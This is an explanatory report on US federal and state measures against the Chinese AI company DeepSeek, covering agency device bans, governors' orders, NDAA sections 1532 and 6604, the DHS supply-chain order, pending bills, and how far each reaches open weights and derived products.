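# US government bans on DeepSeek and the congressional investigation of the company

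## DeepSeek and the ways US governments keep software off their systems

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that makes large language models, the kind of system that runs a chatbot. Since January 2025, federal agencies, state governors, Congress and the Department of Homeland Security have each barred its products from some part of the government's equipment, networks or contracts. A House committee has also investigated the company and called it a tool of the Chinese Communist Party. These measures apply to government property and business. Even the broadest federal order so far leaves private people and firms in the United States free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

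### The company and the release of R1

DeepSeek began as AI research at High-Flyer, an algorithmic-trading hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng. The fund spun off that research as a separate company in July 2023. High-Flyer owned DeepSeek when American officials began writing rules about it, according to a February 2025 post on Inside Global Tech, a blog by government-contracts lawyers. Federal bills and statutes therefore tend to name both the fund and the company, so that the rules also cover a successor product from another High-Flyer firm.

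In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding, raising about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang personally put in around 20 billion yuan and that, contrary to earlier speculation, a state chip fund did not lead the round. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions did join a further round of nearly $16 billion in October 2026, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. This state-backed investment is relevant to who influences DeepSeek now, but it is not evidence for claims that officials made about the company in early 2025.

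DeepSeek began to draw American attention on January 20, 2025, when it released R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained an early version, R1-Zero. The developers gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. They rewarded correct final answers and a required format, but did not specify how the model should reason. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method needed no human-written examples of reasoning, which are slow and costly to collect.

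DeepSeek's model drew more notice for its price than for its method. It seemed to match the leading American models for less than $6 million worth of computing on older, weaker chips. Inside Global Tech reported that some industry observers doubted this, but by late January the DeepSeek app was the most downloaded in the United States, and on January 27 the share price of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by more than a sixth. In *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*, Nover called R1 the first Chinese model to take the AI world by storm. Within days of its launch, government employees had a Chinese AI product on their phones, and no one had yet written a rule about it. The rules that followed generally name the company or its products at large, so they did not lapse when DeepSeek moved on from R1 to newer models, including V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September.

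### Hosted service, open weights and derived products

People use DeepSeek's *hosted service* when they open its app, visit its website or connect other software to its programming interface. The service sends whatever they type to the company's servers.

DeepSeek also publishes the *open weights* of its models, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download them and run the model without contacting the company. This *self-hosted copy* may run on an agency's own server or in an American company's data center, and the user's text need not leave the machine. The worry that data will flow to China therefore applies fully to the hosted service but much less to a self-hosted copy. Other worries, about what the model has learned to say or how easily someone can misuse it, apply to both.

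A *derived product* is software or a model that someone has built on, adapted from or trained with a DeepSeek model. Some early examples came from DeepSeek itself, which used R1's answers to train smaller models that had begun as Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, or Llama, from the American company Meta. Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. Developers ordinarily do this with their own models, but it causes disputes when the outputs belong to a competitor that forbids it, as American companies accuse DeepSeek of doing.

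Products derived from DeepSeek's models are hard to police. A rule against installing the DeepSeek app does not cover a Llama model trained on R1's outputs or an American vendor's tool that contains a DeepSeek model, and an agency that buys such a tool may not know what is in it. The 2026 Homeland Security order tries to cover these products by extending to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the official notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

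### Five legal tools and three precedents

The quickest tool is an agency's own IT policy, because the officials who run its computers can set one without a vote or a public process. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates Pentagon networks, began blocking DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, after reports that Defense Department employees had used it on government devices for about two days. NASA's chief AI officer sent staff a memo about DeepSeek three days later. Such a policy applies only to one agency's staff and equipment, and the agency can easily withdraw it.

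A governor's directive covers a state's executive branch. Virginia's Executive Order 46, of February 11, 2025, applies to executive offices, secretariats and executive branch agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed executive order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. It also binds contractors who use state equipment and anyone on a state-run wireless network, but it does not list the legislature or cities.

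A statute is slower to get and harder to undo, since Congress must pass it and the president must ordinarily sign it. In December 2022 President Biden signed a law against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, on federal devices. Nover wrote that the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which two House members introduced in February 2025, would work in much the same way. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, a Senate bill, S. 765, defines a "covered application" and gives the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, 60 days to write removal standards, so the working rule would still have to be drafted after enactment. Laws of this type are *device bans*, which cover equipment that the government owns or manages. Reaching private contractors' equipment takes a further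 step, which Inside Global Tech expected the council that writes federal purchasing rules might take.

Few stand-alone bills get that far, so legislators look for a larger bill to carry them, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defense policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as one of the few "must-pass" bills that Congress takes up each year. A clause in it has the same legal force as any other statute, but the bill is almost certain to pass, and defense contracts give it leverage.

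The precedent is Section 889 of the 2019 defense act, which banned "covered" telecommunications equipment and services, chiefly those of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) treats it as the most notable case of a method that Congress has refined over a decade. Such bans can apply to ordinary commercial goods and very small purchases, which other procurement rules often exempt. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), applied the same method to AI and named DeepSeek and High-Flyer. Freshfields advises that even subcontractors and suppliers several steps down should expect to certify that they comply, at the risk of a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which the government uses against firms that defraud it. The defense clause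 covers fewer agencies than a government-wide device ban would, but it reaches much further into the companies that supply them.

The last tool is an order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act grew out of a 2017 Homeland Security directive that told executive branch agencies to stop using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Before the act, single agencies or small groups of them dealt with supply chain threats ad hoc, according to the rule that implements it (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021).

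The act created the council itself, with members from seven parts of the executive branch and a chair from the Office of Management and Budget. A case runs roughly as follows:

1. An agency or a private party refers a supplier or product to the council.
2. The council reviews public and non-public information. If it finds a serious enough risk, it recommends *exclusion* (agencies stop buying the product), *removal* (they take it off their systems) or both.
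3. The council notifies the company, which may argue against the recommendation.
4. One of three officials decides whether to issue the order: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defense agencies, or the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.
5. Agencies comply, or ask that official in writing for an exception, with a compelling justification and an account of how they would reduce the risk.

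The order also binds contractors. A standard contract clause forbids them to supply a banned product or use it in their government work, and PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that they must keep checking SAM.gov, the federal contracting website, for new orders. The first public order came only in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence issued one against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) observed that the rules leave a company little recourse once an order exists. Homeland Security issued its order against DeepSeek in July 2026 and made it public that October, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026).

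The council's rule, like the statute, does not allow an order based solely on the foreign ownership of an otherwise qualified supplier. Foreign ties may count only as one factor among several, so an order against DeepSeek needs some further ground. The rule also lets the government withhold its reasons when national security requires it, in which case outsiders may know that a further ground must exist but be unable to judge how strong it is.

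Kaspersky's antivirus software depends on the company for updates, Huawei's telecommunications equipment for servicing, and TikTok's video app for servers, so cutting off the company largely cuts off the product. The same is true of DeepSeek's hosted service. But DeepSeek's open weights keep working on other people's computers whatever happens to the company, and the older rules offer little guidance on how to handle them.

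### The Select Committee

The House created the Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party in 2023. Its founding resolution gives it no legislative jurisdiction and no authority to act on any bill. Its "sole authority" is to investigate the party's economic, technological and security progress and its competition with the United States, and to recommend policy. It may hold public hearings, and its *Committee Rules* for the current Congress provide for reports and subpoenas. To turn one of its recommendations into law, a member has to introduce a bill and get it through the ordinary committees.

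A Select Committee report does not ban anything, and its influence depends on whether agencies and other legislators act on it. The House also assigned this committee to focus on rivalry with China, so it will tend to ask how a company serves China. That is a reason to check its evidence closely, but hardly a reason to dismiss it.

*Export controls* are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China. R1 led people to ask whether the controls had failed or DeepSeek had got around them. *Race framing* means presenting AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win by moving faster. People in Washington who want DeepSeek off government phones have often also used the race framing, but a person can support removing DeepSeek to protect the data on those phones without accepting that framing.

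### Chronology

The entry for June 17, 2026 is the least well supported, because Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) attributes the news to unnamed sources.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| January 24, 2025 | The Navy tells service members not to use DeepSeek | Inside Global Tech |
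| January 28, 2025 | The Pentagon's network agency begins blocking DeepSeek | Inside Global Tech |
| January 28, 2025 | The White House confirms a National Security Council review | Inside Global Tech |
| January 29, 2025 | Senator Josh Hawley introduces a bill to separate US and Chinese AI development | Inside Global Tech |
| About January 30, 2025 | The House's administrative office bars DeepSeek from House devices | Inside Global Tech |
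| January 31, 2025 | NASA bars DeepSeek from its devices and networks | Inside Global Tech |
| January 31, 2025 | Texas becomes the first state with a ban | Inside Global Tech |
| February 7, 2025 | House members introduce the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Inside Global Tech |
| February 10, 2025 | New York announces a ban on state devices and networks | Inside Global Tech |
| February 11, 2025 | Virginia's governor signs Executive Order 46 | Digital Policy Alert |
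| April 2025 | The Select Committee publishes its report on DeepSeek | The committee |
| December 18, 2025 | The fiscal 2026 defense act becomes law | Crowell & Moring |
| February 2026 | The US company Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of distilling its Claude models | Anthropic |
| June 17, 2026 | The US reportedly delays blacklisting DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms | Newsquawk |
| June 18, 2026 | Press reports give details of DeepSeek's first outside funding | Jiang |
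| July 24, 2026 | Homeland Security issues its exclusion and removal order | Bot Mutiny |
| October 2026 | State-backed institutions join a funding round of nearly $16 billion | The Information |
| October 20, 2026 | The Federal Register publishes the Homeland Security order | Bot Mutiny |

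## Bans on state and federal government devices in 2025

Agency technology chiefs, the House's administrative office and state governors issued the first bans, which did not require a vote. They acted separately, most of them within about ten weeks. Their rules differ on whose devices they cover, what counts as DeepSeek and who may still use it.

### Federal bodies

The Navy usually gets credit for the first ban, though it denies having issued one. On January 24, 2025, it emailed sailors that they should not use DeepSeek "in any capacity", at work or privately, because of "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage". After the email reached the press, a Navy spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2025) that people had misread it, since guidance from September 2023 already kept sailors from using publicly accessible AI tools and DeepSeek was only the latest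 example. But that guidance is based on a general concern that AI services save whatever people type into them, which does not explain the ban on personal use or the mention of the model's origin. The email therefore seems to have gone somewhat further than a reminder.

Pentagon staff were already using DeepSeek on work computers when the Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking it on January 28. According to *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, the next day some staff saw a "Website Blocked" notice that cited operational reasons, while others could still reach the site. The military services also had no common policy. The Air Force had no guidance specific to DeepSeek, and Army guidance from June 2024 discouraged commands from banning generative AI outright.

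NASA's chief AI officer wrote to staff on January 31 that DeepSeek's servers "operate outside of the United States, raising national security and privacy concerns", according to CNBC's *NASA becomes latest federal agency to block China’s DeepSeek* (2025). The memo barred DeepSeek from government-issued devices and agency networks. It also barred staff from using DeepSeek with NASA's data, even on their own phones. Staff could still use it privately on those phones.

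The House's chief administrative officer gave a different reason at about the same time: "Threat actors are already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software and infect devices." "Threat actors" is security jargon for hackers of any kind, so the warning was more about malware than about Beijing reading staff's prompts. *House Offices Warned to Not Use DeepSeek* (Richman, 2025) reported the notice, which covered House phones, computers and tablets. A device with the app on it could lose access to House systems until someone removed the app.

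By mid-March, Commerce Department bureaus had also banned DeepSeek on government devices. Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on govt devices* (2025) quotes one mass email telling staff that "access to the new Chinese based AI DeepSeek is broadly prohibited" on government-furnished equipment, to keep the department's systems safe. The email told them not to download, view or access any DeepSeek app or website, but it did not mention personal devices.

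The Energy Department went furthest. It blocked DeepSeek in January, and in a March memo its chief information officer extended the rule to personal devices that staff use to reach any department network, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. The memo allowed conditional exceptions for AI research at the national laboratories. A former Treasury official told FedScoop that the Treasury did not need to single out DeepSeek because its existing supply chain rules would have kept it out. Reuters could not determine how many agencies had their own rules on DeepSeek.

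### State governments

Texas was the first state to announce a ban, on January 31, according to Lathan's Associated Press article *Texas governor orders ban on DeepSeek, RedNote for government devices* (2025). Tennessee may have imposed one earlier. Its technology office blocked DeepSeek on January 30, the day after a state advisory council discussed it, according to a timeline in the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025). The governor did not announce that ban until March.

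| State | Instrument and date | What it bars | Where it applies | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Governor's order, January 31 | DeepSeek and five other named apps | State devices, and personal devices used for work | None stated |
| New York | Governor's directive, February 10 | The DeepSeek app | Devices and networks run by the state's central IT office | The state university falls outside the formal ban |
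| Virginia | Executive order, February 11 | Any application DeepSeek has developed | State devices and state-run wireless networks | Public safety, as certified by a state secretary |
| Tennessee | Block on January 30, announced March 6 | DeepSeek and Manus | State devices and network | None stated |
| Kansas | Statute, signed April 8 | DeepSeek's models, and any model a "country of concern" controls | State devices and networks | Police work and cybersecurity investigations |

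Texas added DeepSeek, two social media apps and three stock-trading apps to its existing list of prohibited technologies. The rule covers contractors as well as employees, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott expanded the list in January 2026 and made the state's cyber command responsible for finding further additions, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List*.

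New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, banned DeepSeek on state government devices, citing concerns about foreign surveillance and censorship, including the use of DeepSeek to "harvest user data and steal technology secrets". The ban is based on an acceptable-use policy for AI that the state had adopted the year before, according to Audacy's *'SERIOUS CONCERNS': Hochul issues ban on DeepSeek AI for NY gov devices*. It covers only equipment managed by the state's central IT office, so the state university system (SUNY) had to decide for itself. SUNY told its state-operated campuses to adopt the ban but set up an exception for research. A researcher who wants to use DeepSeek needs prior written approval from the campus's head of research, and the campus's security chief must check that the access won't endanger campus networks.

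Virginia's order gives the most detailed reasons and sets the shortest deadlines. Governor Glenn Youngkin's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) cites published security research on the app's data transmission, its weak safeguards and an exposed database. Staff and contractors had one day to delete the app, and each executive agency had a week to confirm compliance in writing. Other parts of state government could comply in whatever way suited their technology.

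Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, banned DeepSeek from the state network, citing censorship and propaganda, biased output, data collection and weak security. The Office of the Tennessee Governor's announcement, *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (2025), applied all four concerns to Manus too, an AI tool that had launched that day. It is hard to see how the state could have examined Manus's security in a few hours. The state also did not finish its written assessment of DeepSeek until March 25, almost three weeks after the announcement. The assessment cites news articles, security companies' posts and a press release, and describes none of the state's own tests. It may still be right about DeepSeek, but officials had already made the decision it justified.

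Kansas is the only one of the five that used a statute. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* (2025) bars any "artificial intelligence platform of concern" and requires agencies to delete their accounts on such platforms. The term covers DeepSeek, any other model that the company or its successors own or control, and any model "controlled, directly or indirectly, by a country of concern". Those countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

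That last clause comes close to a *country-of-origin ban*, a rule that bars AI from any developer based in or controlled from a particular country. However, the Kansas test is whether the country controls the model. A private Chinese company's model might or might not meet that test, and the act doesn't define control or say who decides. Other states had the same difficulty in drafting. Nebraska's executive order covers software made or owned by "affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party", while Alabama's governor banned DeepSeek, Manus and "similar harmful technologies", a phrase that the state's IT staff must largely interpret for themselves.

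On April 14, 2025, StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* listed 12 states that had announced bans. Seven of those bans came between March 5 and April 8, after Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood wrote to 47 governors on March 3 urging them to act. The letters may have helped, but Tennessee's block and the Kansas bill came before them.

BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*, an undated article apparently from late 2025, gives the latest count of states with bans as "at least 17". The count includes Pennsylvania, where only the Treasury Department had acted. It leaves out Montana, where the attorney general banned DeepSeek in the state's Justice Department, and Louisiana, whose governor ordered schools, universities and agencies to stop using certain foreign AI models, according to MeriTalk SLG. Adding those two gives 19, and the number in December 2026 may well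 be higher.

### How a block works and what gets past it

Agencies can use software on the devices they manage to prevent forbidden apps from being installed, or to delete them. They can also filter their networks to block connections to listed domains, which affects personal devices while they are on the network. Virginia Tech, a public university, blocked DeepSeek's website and app on its wired network, campus wifi and VPN (the encrypted link that staff use from elsewhere) from February 12, 2025, according to Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia bans DeepSeek app and web access* (2025). The block applied to students' own phones on campus wifi, but not when they used a mobile connection.

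To block DeepSeek, an agency needs a list of the web addresses the app uses. The Department of Agriculture relies on Microsoft, whose Defender software rates online services by risk. The department has blocked DeepSeek since January 28, along with other public AI sites that Microsoft rates as risky. The Transportation Department formally blocked DeepSeek on January 30, but an official told FedScoop that it had trouble at first finding all the addresses.

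As first written, a Kansas bill would have required agencies to prohibit any application that "allows users to access" a platform of concern. The sponsor had that clause removed before the House passed the bill because the wording also covered web browsers, according to Startland News.

These filters don't detect self-hosted copies, which make no connection to DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that military personnel had been downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code to their workstations since the fall of 2024, and that security teams raised no concern because they had not realized it was Chinese. After R1 came out, some of the military services had to search individual machines for the code.

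Thousands of Defense Department staff were also using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorized platform that does not connect them directly to Chinese servers. Ask Sage's chief executive, who had an interest in reporting a large number, gave that figure. Blocking DeepSeek's website would not have stopped this use, nor would it have needed to if the concern was data flowing to China.

Whether a ban covers self-hosted copies of DeepSeek's models depends on its wording. Virginia bans "applications", and a file of model parameters is not obviously an application. Virginia Tech read the order as covering the app and the website, and referred researchers with downloaded models to its computing center for guidance. Kansas bans the "model", so a copy on a state server seems to fall under the act, which has no exception for research. The Energy Department's guidance appears equally broad. The University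 of Idaho restricted DeepSeek in August 2025 to protect its federally funded research, and *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (Ewart and Nomura, 2025) listed downloadable open-weight models among the products concerned.

Bans are even harder to enforce on products built with DeepSeek. Tennessee's advisory council expected vendors to start using DeepSeek because it is cheap, which could bring it into software the state already trusts. The council recommended that the state keep adding DeepSeek variants to its block list, ask vendors how they process state data, and prohibit DeepSeek in contracts. A contract clause would at least make the vendor responsible, since the vendor knows what is in its product.

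### Evidence of use, and whether the bans were symbolic

Public evidence that officials used DeepSeek comes mostly from the Pentagon. On February 10, 2025, four senators from both parties asked its acting chief information officer how many employees had connected to Chinese servers, whether sensitive information had left the network, and what the department had done about the people involved. The Office of Senator Budd (2025) published the letter, which set a deadline of March 4. No reply appears to be public.

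Little other information is public about whether government staff used DeepSeek. The Department of Agriculture told FedScoop in mid-2025 that its filter had stopped one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January, but did not say whether anyone had used it before the block. White House staff informally asked a number of agencies whether they had used it, and a former official said nothing significant came of those inquiries. The Energy Department requires staff to report violations to a local security officer. No agency or state seems to have announced disciplining anyone.

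Critics can fairly call the bans symbolic, because there was so little use of DeepSeek to stop. A former government official made a similar argument to FedScoop, saying that agencies had already restricted DeepSeek and that the people who did use it may have had good reasons. The official thought Congress would do more good by giving federal staff better tools, so that they had no need for "worse Chinese models in the first place". The Navy's and the Treasury's accounts of their own rules support the claim that agencies had already restricted DeepSeek.

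The usual argument is that security offices routinely restrict apps, and the House is the best example. The same administrative office has banned WhatsApp, an American messaging app, from staff devices, at least partially banned Microsoft's Copilot, and limited staff to the paid version of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). It would therefore have had reason to block a new chatbot with servers abroad even without a specific concern about China. A block also causes little disruption when staff have other tools. Virginia Tech, for example, directed its staff to Copilot in the notice that announced its ban.

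The effect of a ban depends on what the agency allowed before. Where staff may use only approved software, naming DeepSeek changes almost nothing. At the Pentagon, people had been using the website for days, so the block ended access they were using. The state bans also created duties that blocking the website alone would not, such as Texas's rule for personal phones and Virginia's compliance reports. Texas Governor Greg Abbott spoke of stopping the Chinese Communist Party from infiltrating critical infrastructure, a much larger claim than is needed to justify blocking a website.

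The military's bans were also more limited than their publicity suggested, because an agency's block does not stop a contractor from building on DeepSeek. *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (Axios, March 2026) distinguished the bans from a formal finding that a company is a supply chain risk.

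## Acts and bills in Congress on DeepSeek and Chinese AI models

In the fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law in December 2025, Congress stopped defense contractors from using DeepSeek in their government work. The Pentagon could block DeepSeek on its own networks, but it needed Congress to restrict contractors. Two sections of the act appear to be the only federal statutes that name the company. The main stand-alone bills, which range from a device ban to a proposal that might have sent private users to prison, have not become law.

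| Text | What it does | Whom it binds | Exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley bill (S. 321), January 2025 | Bans importing Chinese AI, exporting AI to China, joint research and some investment | Private people and companies | None stated | In committee |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (H.R. 1121 and S. 765), February 2025 | Requires removal of the DeepSeek application and its High-Flyer successors | Executive agencies | Law enforcement, national security, security researchers | H.R. 1121 in committee |
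| No Adversarial AI Act (S. 2177 and H.R. 4142), June 2025 | Creates a public list of AI from four countries, which agencies must consider removing | Executive agencies | Research, testing, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, mission-critical work | Both in committee |
| Section 1532, December 2025 | Bans any AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer's other companies | Defense Department and its contractors | Waivers, case by case | Law |
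| Section 6604, December 2025 | Requires removal of the DeepSeek application and its successors | Intelligence agencies' national security systems | National security and research | Law |

### The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced H.R. 1121, U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), with 17 co-sponsors from both parties, including the chairman and the senior Democrat of the Select Committee. The bill and its Senate counterpart, S. 765, leave it to the Office of Management and Budget to write the standards for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies' systems. The standards must include exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security researchers. An agency that uses an exception must document how it will reduce the risk.

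The bill covers "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service that High-Flyer, or a company it owns, develops or provides. This wording suits a phone app but, like Virginia's order, may not cover open weights. It also may not cover an American cloud company that runs the model, since that company is not High-Flyer. Representative Darin LaHood, the lead Republican sponsor, also described the bill mainly as a phone ban, saying that it would "ban the app from federal workers' phones", according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*.

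A letter from the South Carolina Attorney General urged Congress to treat DeepSeek as it had treated TikTok two years before, arguing that China wants to steal American secrets and that DeepSeek can do so. Congress Docket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* records no action on H.R. 1121 after February 7, 2025, when the House received the bill and referred it to the Oversight Committee.

### Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defense act

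Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the annual defense bill, as Lawfare observed, and DeepSeek followed that pattern. Section 1532 applies to a developer's AI of every kind, where H.R. 1121 applies to an application. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a copy of the text in an online archive of AI laws, defines "covered artificial intelligence" as any AI, or successor AI, whose developer is:

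- DeepSeek;
- High-Flyer;
- an entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports; or
- an entity in which High-Flyer directly or indirectly holds at least 20 percent.

The 20 percent test matters if High-Flyer buys an AI company's shares from other investors, because that purchase might not count as funding the company. The definition still covers DeepSeek after its change of investors in 2026, because it names DeepSeek. It might not cover a new AI company that Liang Wenfeng funded himself, without High-Flyer's support.

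The section covers anything DeepSeek has developed, so it applies to self-hosted copies of its models as well as the hosted service. It probably also applies to the Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The text is less clear about a model that an American company has adapted from DeepSeek's weights, because both companies helped develop it.

The Secretary of Defense had 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require the removal of covered AI from the department's systems and devices. By the same date, contractors had to stop using it "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department". The contractor rule covers contract work on any device, so a programmer who uses DeepSeek to write code for a defense contract violates it even on a private laptop. The rule does not cover work for commercial customers.

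Only the Secretary may grant a waiver, one case at a time, after deciding that it is necessary for one of four purposes:

1. scientifically valid research;
2. evaluation, training, testing or other analysis that national security requires;
3. counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities;
4. mission-critical functions.

The Secretary must then take whatever steps seem necessary to reduce the risk. The list of permitted purposes is broad. The second lets the department study DeepSeek's models, which it would need to do to judge how dangerous they are. The fourth is the broadest because the section does not define a mission-critical function, so a Secretary who wanted to keep a useful tool could probably classify its use as one.

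#### Other Chinese models

Section 1532 lets the Secretary decide whether to remove other Chinese AI. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as an AI company that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, is owned, controlled or influenced by one of those countries without adequate safeguards, or appears on the Commerce Department's list of restricted parties or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Secretary had 30 days to "consider issuing" guidance that would remove such a company's AI if the Secretary found it a risk to national security. If the Secretary issues that guidance, contractors must stop using the AI too. Without it, the section does not restrict the AI. The Secretary could comply by considering the guidance and not issuing it, and the section does not require a report to Congress on the decision.

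Several summaries miss this distinction, probably because the text defines "covered artificial intelligence" and "covered artificial intelligence company" a few lines apart, and only the first is subject to an automatic ban. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) tells clients that the section prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from all four countries and prohibits contractors from using it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) likewise describes a ban on systems from "covered nations". Freshfields more accurately describes the provisions as aimed primarily at one corporate family.

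A contractor who trusts WilmerHale's summary will remove Alibaba's Qwen models from its defense work, which the section does not require. A member of Congress who relied on the Congressional Research Service's brief could wrongly believe that Congress had already banned Chinese AI from the Pentagon. In July 2026, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Secretary for broader restrictions on contractors' use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. No wider guidance from the Secretary of Defense appears to be public.

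### Section 6604 and the intelligence agencies

The defense act's other provision on DeepSeek is worded similarly to H.R. 1121 but covers much less of the government. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the Director of National Intelligence had 60 days, until February 16, 2026, to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". The standards apply to intelligence agencies' national security systems, which are roughly those used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or to hold classified information. They also cover systems that contractors run for these agencies.

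Section 6604 does not mention High-Flyer or AI models in general, so, as with the House bill, it is unclear whether it covers downloaded weights. Its exceptions for research and for "national security purposes" could also be very broad. Nearly everything done on a national security system has a national security purpose. Congress presumably wanted to let analysts examine DeepSeek, and the Director could limit the exception to that, but the statute does not require it.

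Both sections apply to intelligence agencies inside the Defense Department, such as the National Security Agency. Section 1532 matters more for these agencies because it is broader, covering the model as well as the application. The CIA is outside the Defense Department, so section 6604 applies to its own systems. Neither section applies to ordinary civilian agencies such as the Department of Agriculture, which the Homeland Security order of July 2026 covers.

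### The No Adversarial AI Act

On June 25, 2025, Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, proposed a rule that would not depend on naming DeepSeek. The *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommends exclusion and removal orders, 60 days to list any AI that a "foreign adversary" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) has produced or developed. The Office of Management and Budget would have to publish the list within 180 days of enactment, and the council would have to update it at least every 180 days after that. An update could add a new Chinese model without another vote in Congress.

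To have a product removed from the list, its owner must certify to the council, with supporting information, that a foreign adversary did not produce or develop it, and the council must agree. Showing that the product is safe is not enough, so a Chinese company could pass every security test an agency set and store all its data in the United States without getting its product removed.

Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* describes the bill as an attempt to prohibit agencies from using adversarial AI, but the bill's text is weaker. The head of each agency must "review and consider" listed AI for exclusion and removal, using at least their existing powers to keep risky suppliers out of agency purchases. An agency head could therefore review a product and still keep it. The exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, and mission-critical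 work require written notice to the budget office and to committees in both chambers, so Congress would at least learn which agencies wanted to keep Chinese AI and why.

Another drafting problem is that the bill's instruction to make the list uses the term "foreign adversary," which the bill defines as the country itself. A separate, broader definition covers any company based in one of the countries and any company in which owners from there hold 20 percent. Read literally, the list would contain AI made by the Chinese state, and DeepSeek could argue that it does not belong there because it is a private company. The sponsors clearly meant to include companies, and a committee could fix the wording in a line, but none appears to have done so. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* shows the Senate bill still with the Homeland Security Committee and the House version with the Oversight Committee.

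### Senator Hawley's bill and private users

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that concerns everyone, whereas the other bills concern what the government uses. Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek, which it called a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model", although the bill does not name the company.

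The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property from China, and exports to China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese universities, laboratories or companies. After a year, it would ban them from investing in or lending to Chinese AI companies that assist the military, help develop surveillance or are involved in human rights abuses.

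Early coverage was partly right that the import ban would make downloading DeepSeek a crime. TechInformed reported that the bill would prohibit Americans from downloading models such as R1, with up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. The bill never mentions downloading and does not define importation, but it defines technology to include software and covers intellectual property, which can be transferred electronically. A court could well treat a download as an import. The Commerce Department would have had to write regulations within 90 days and could have settled the question in them.

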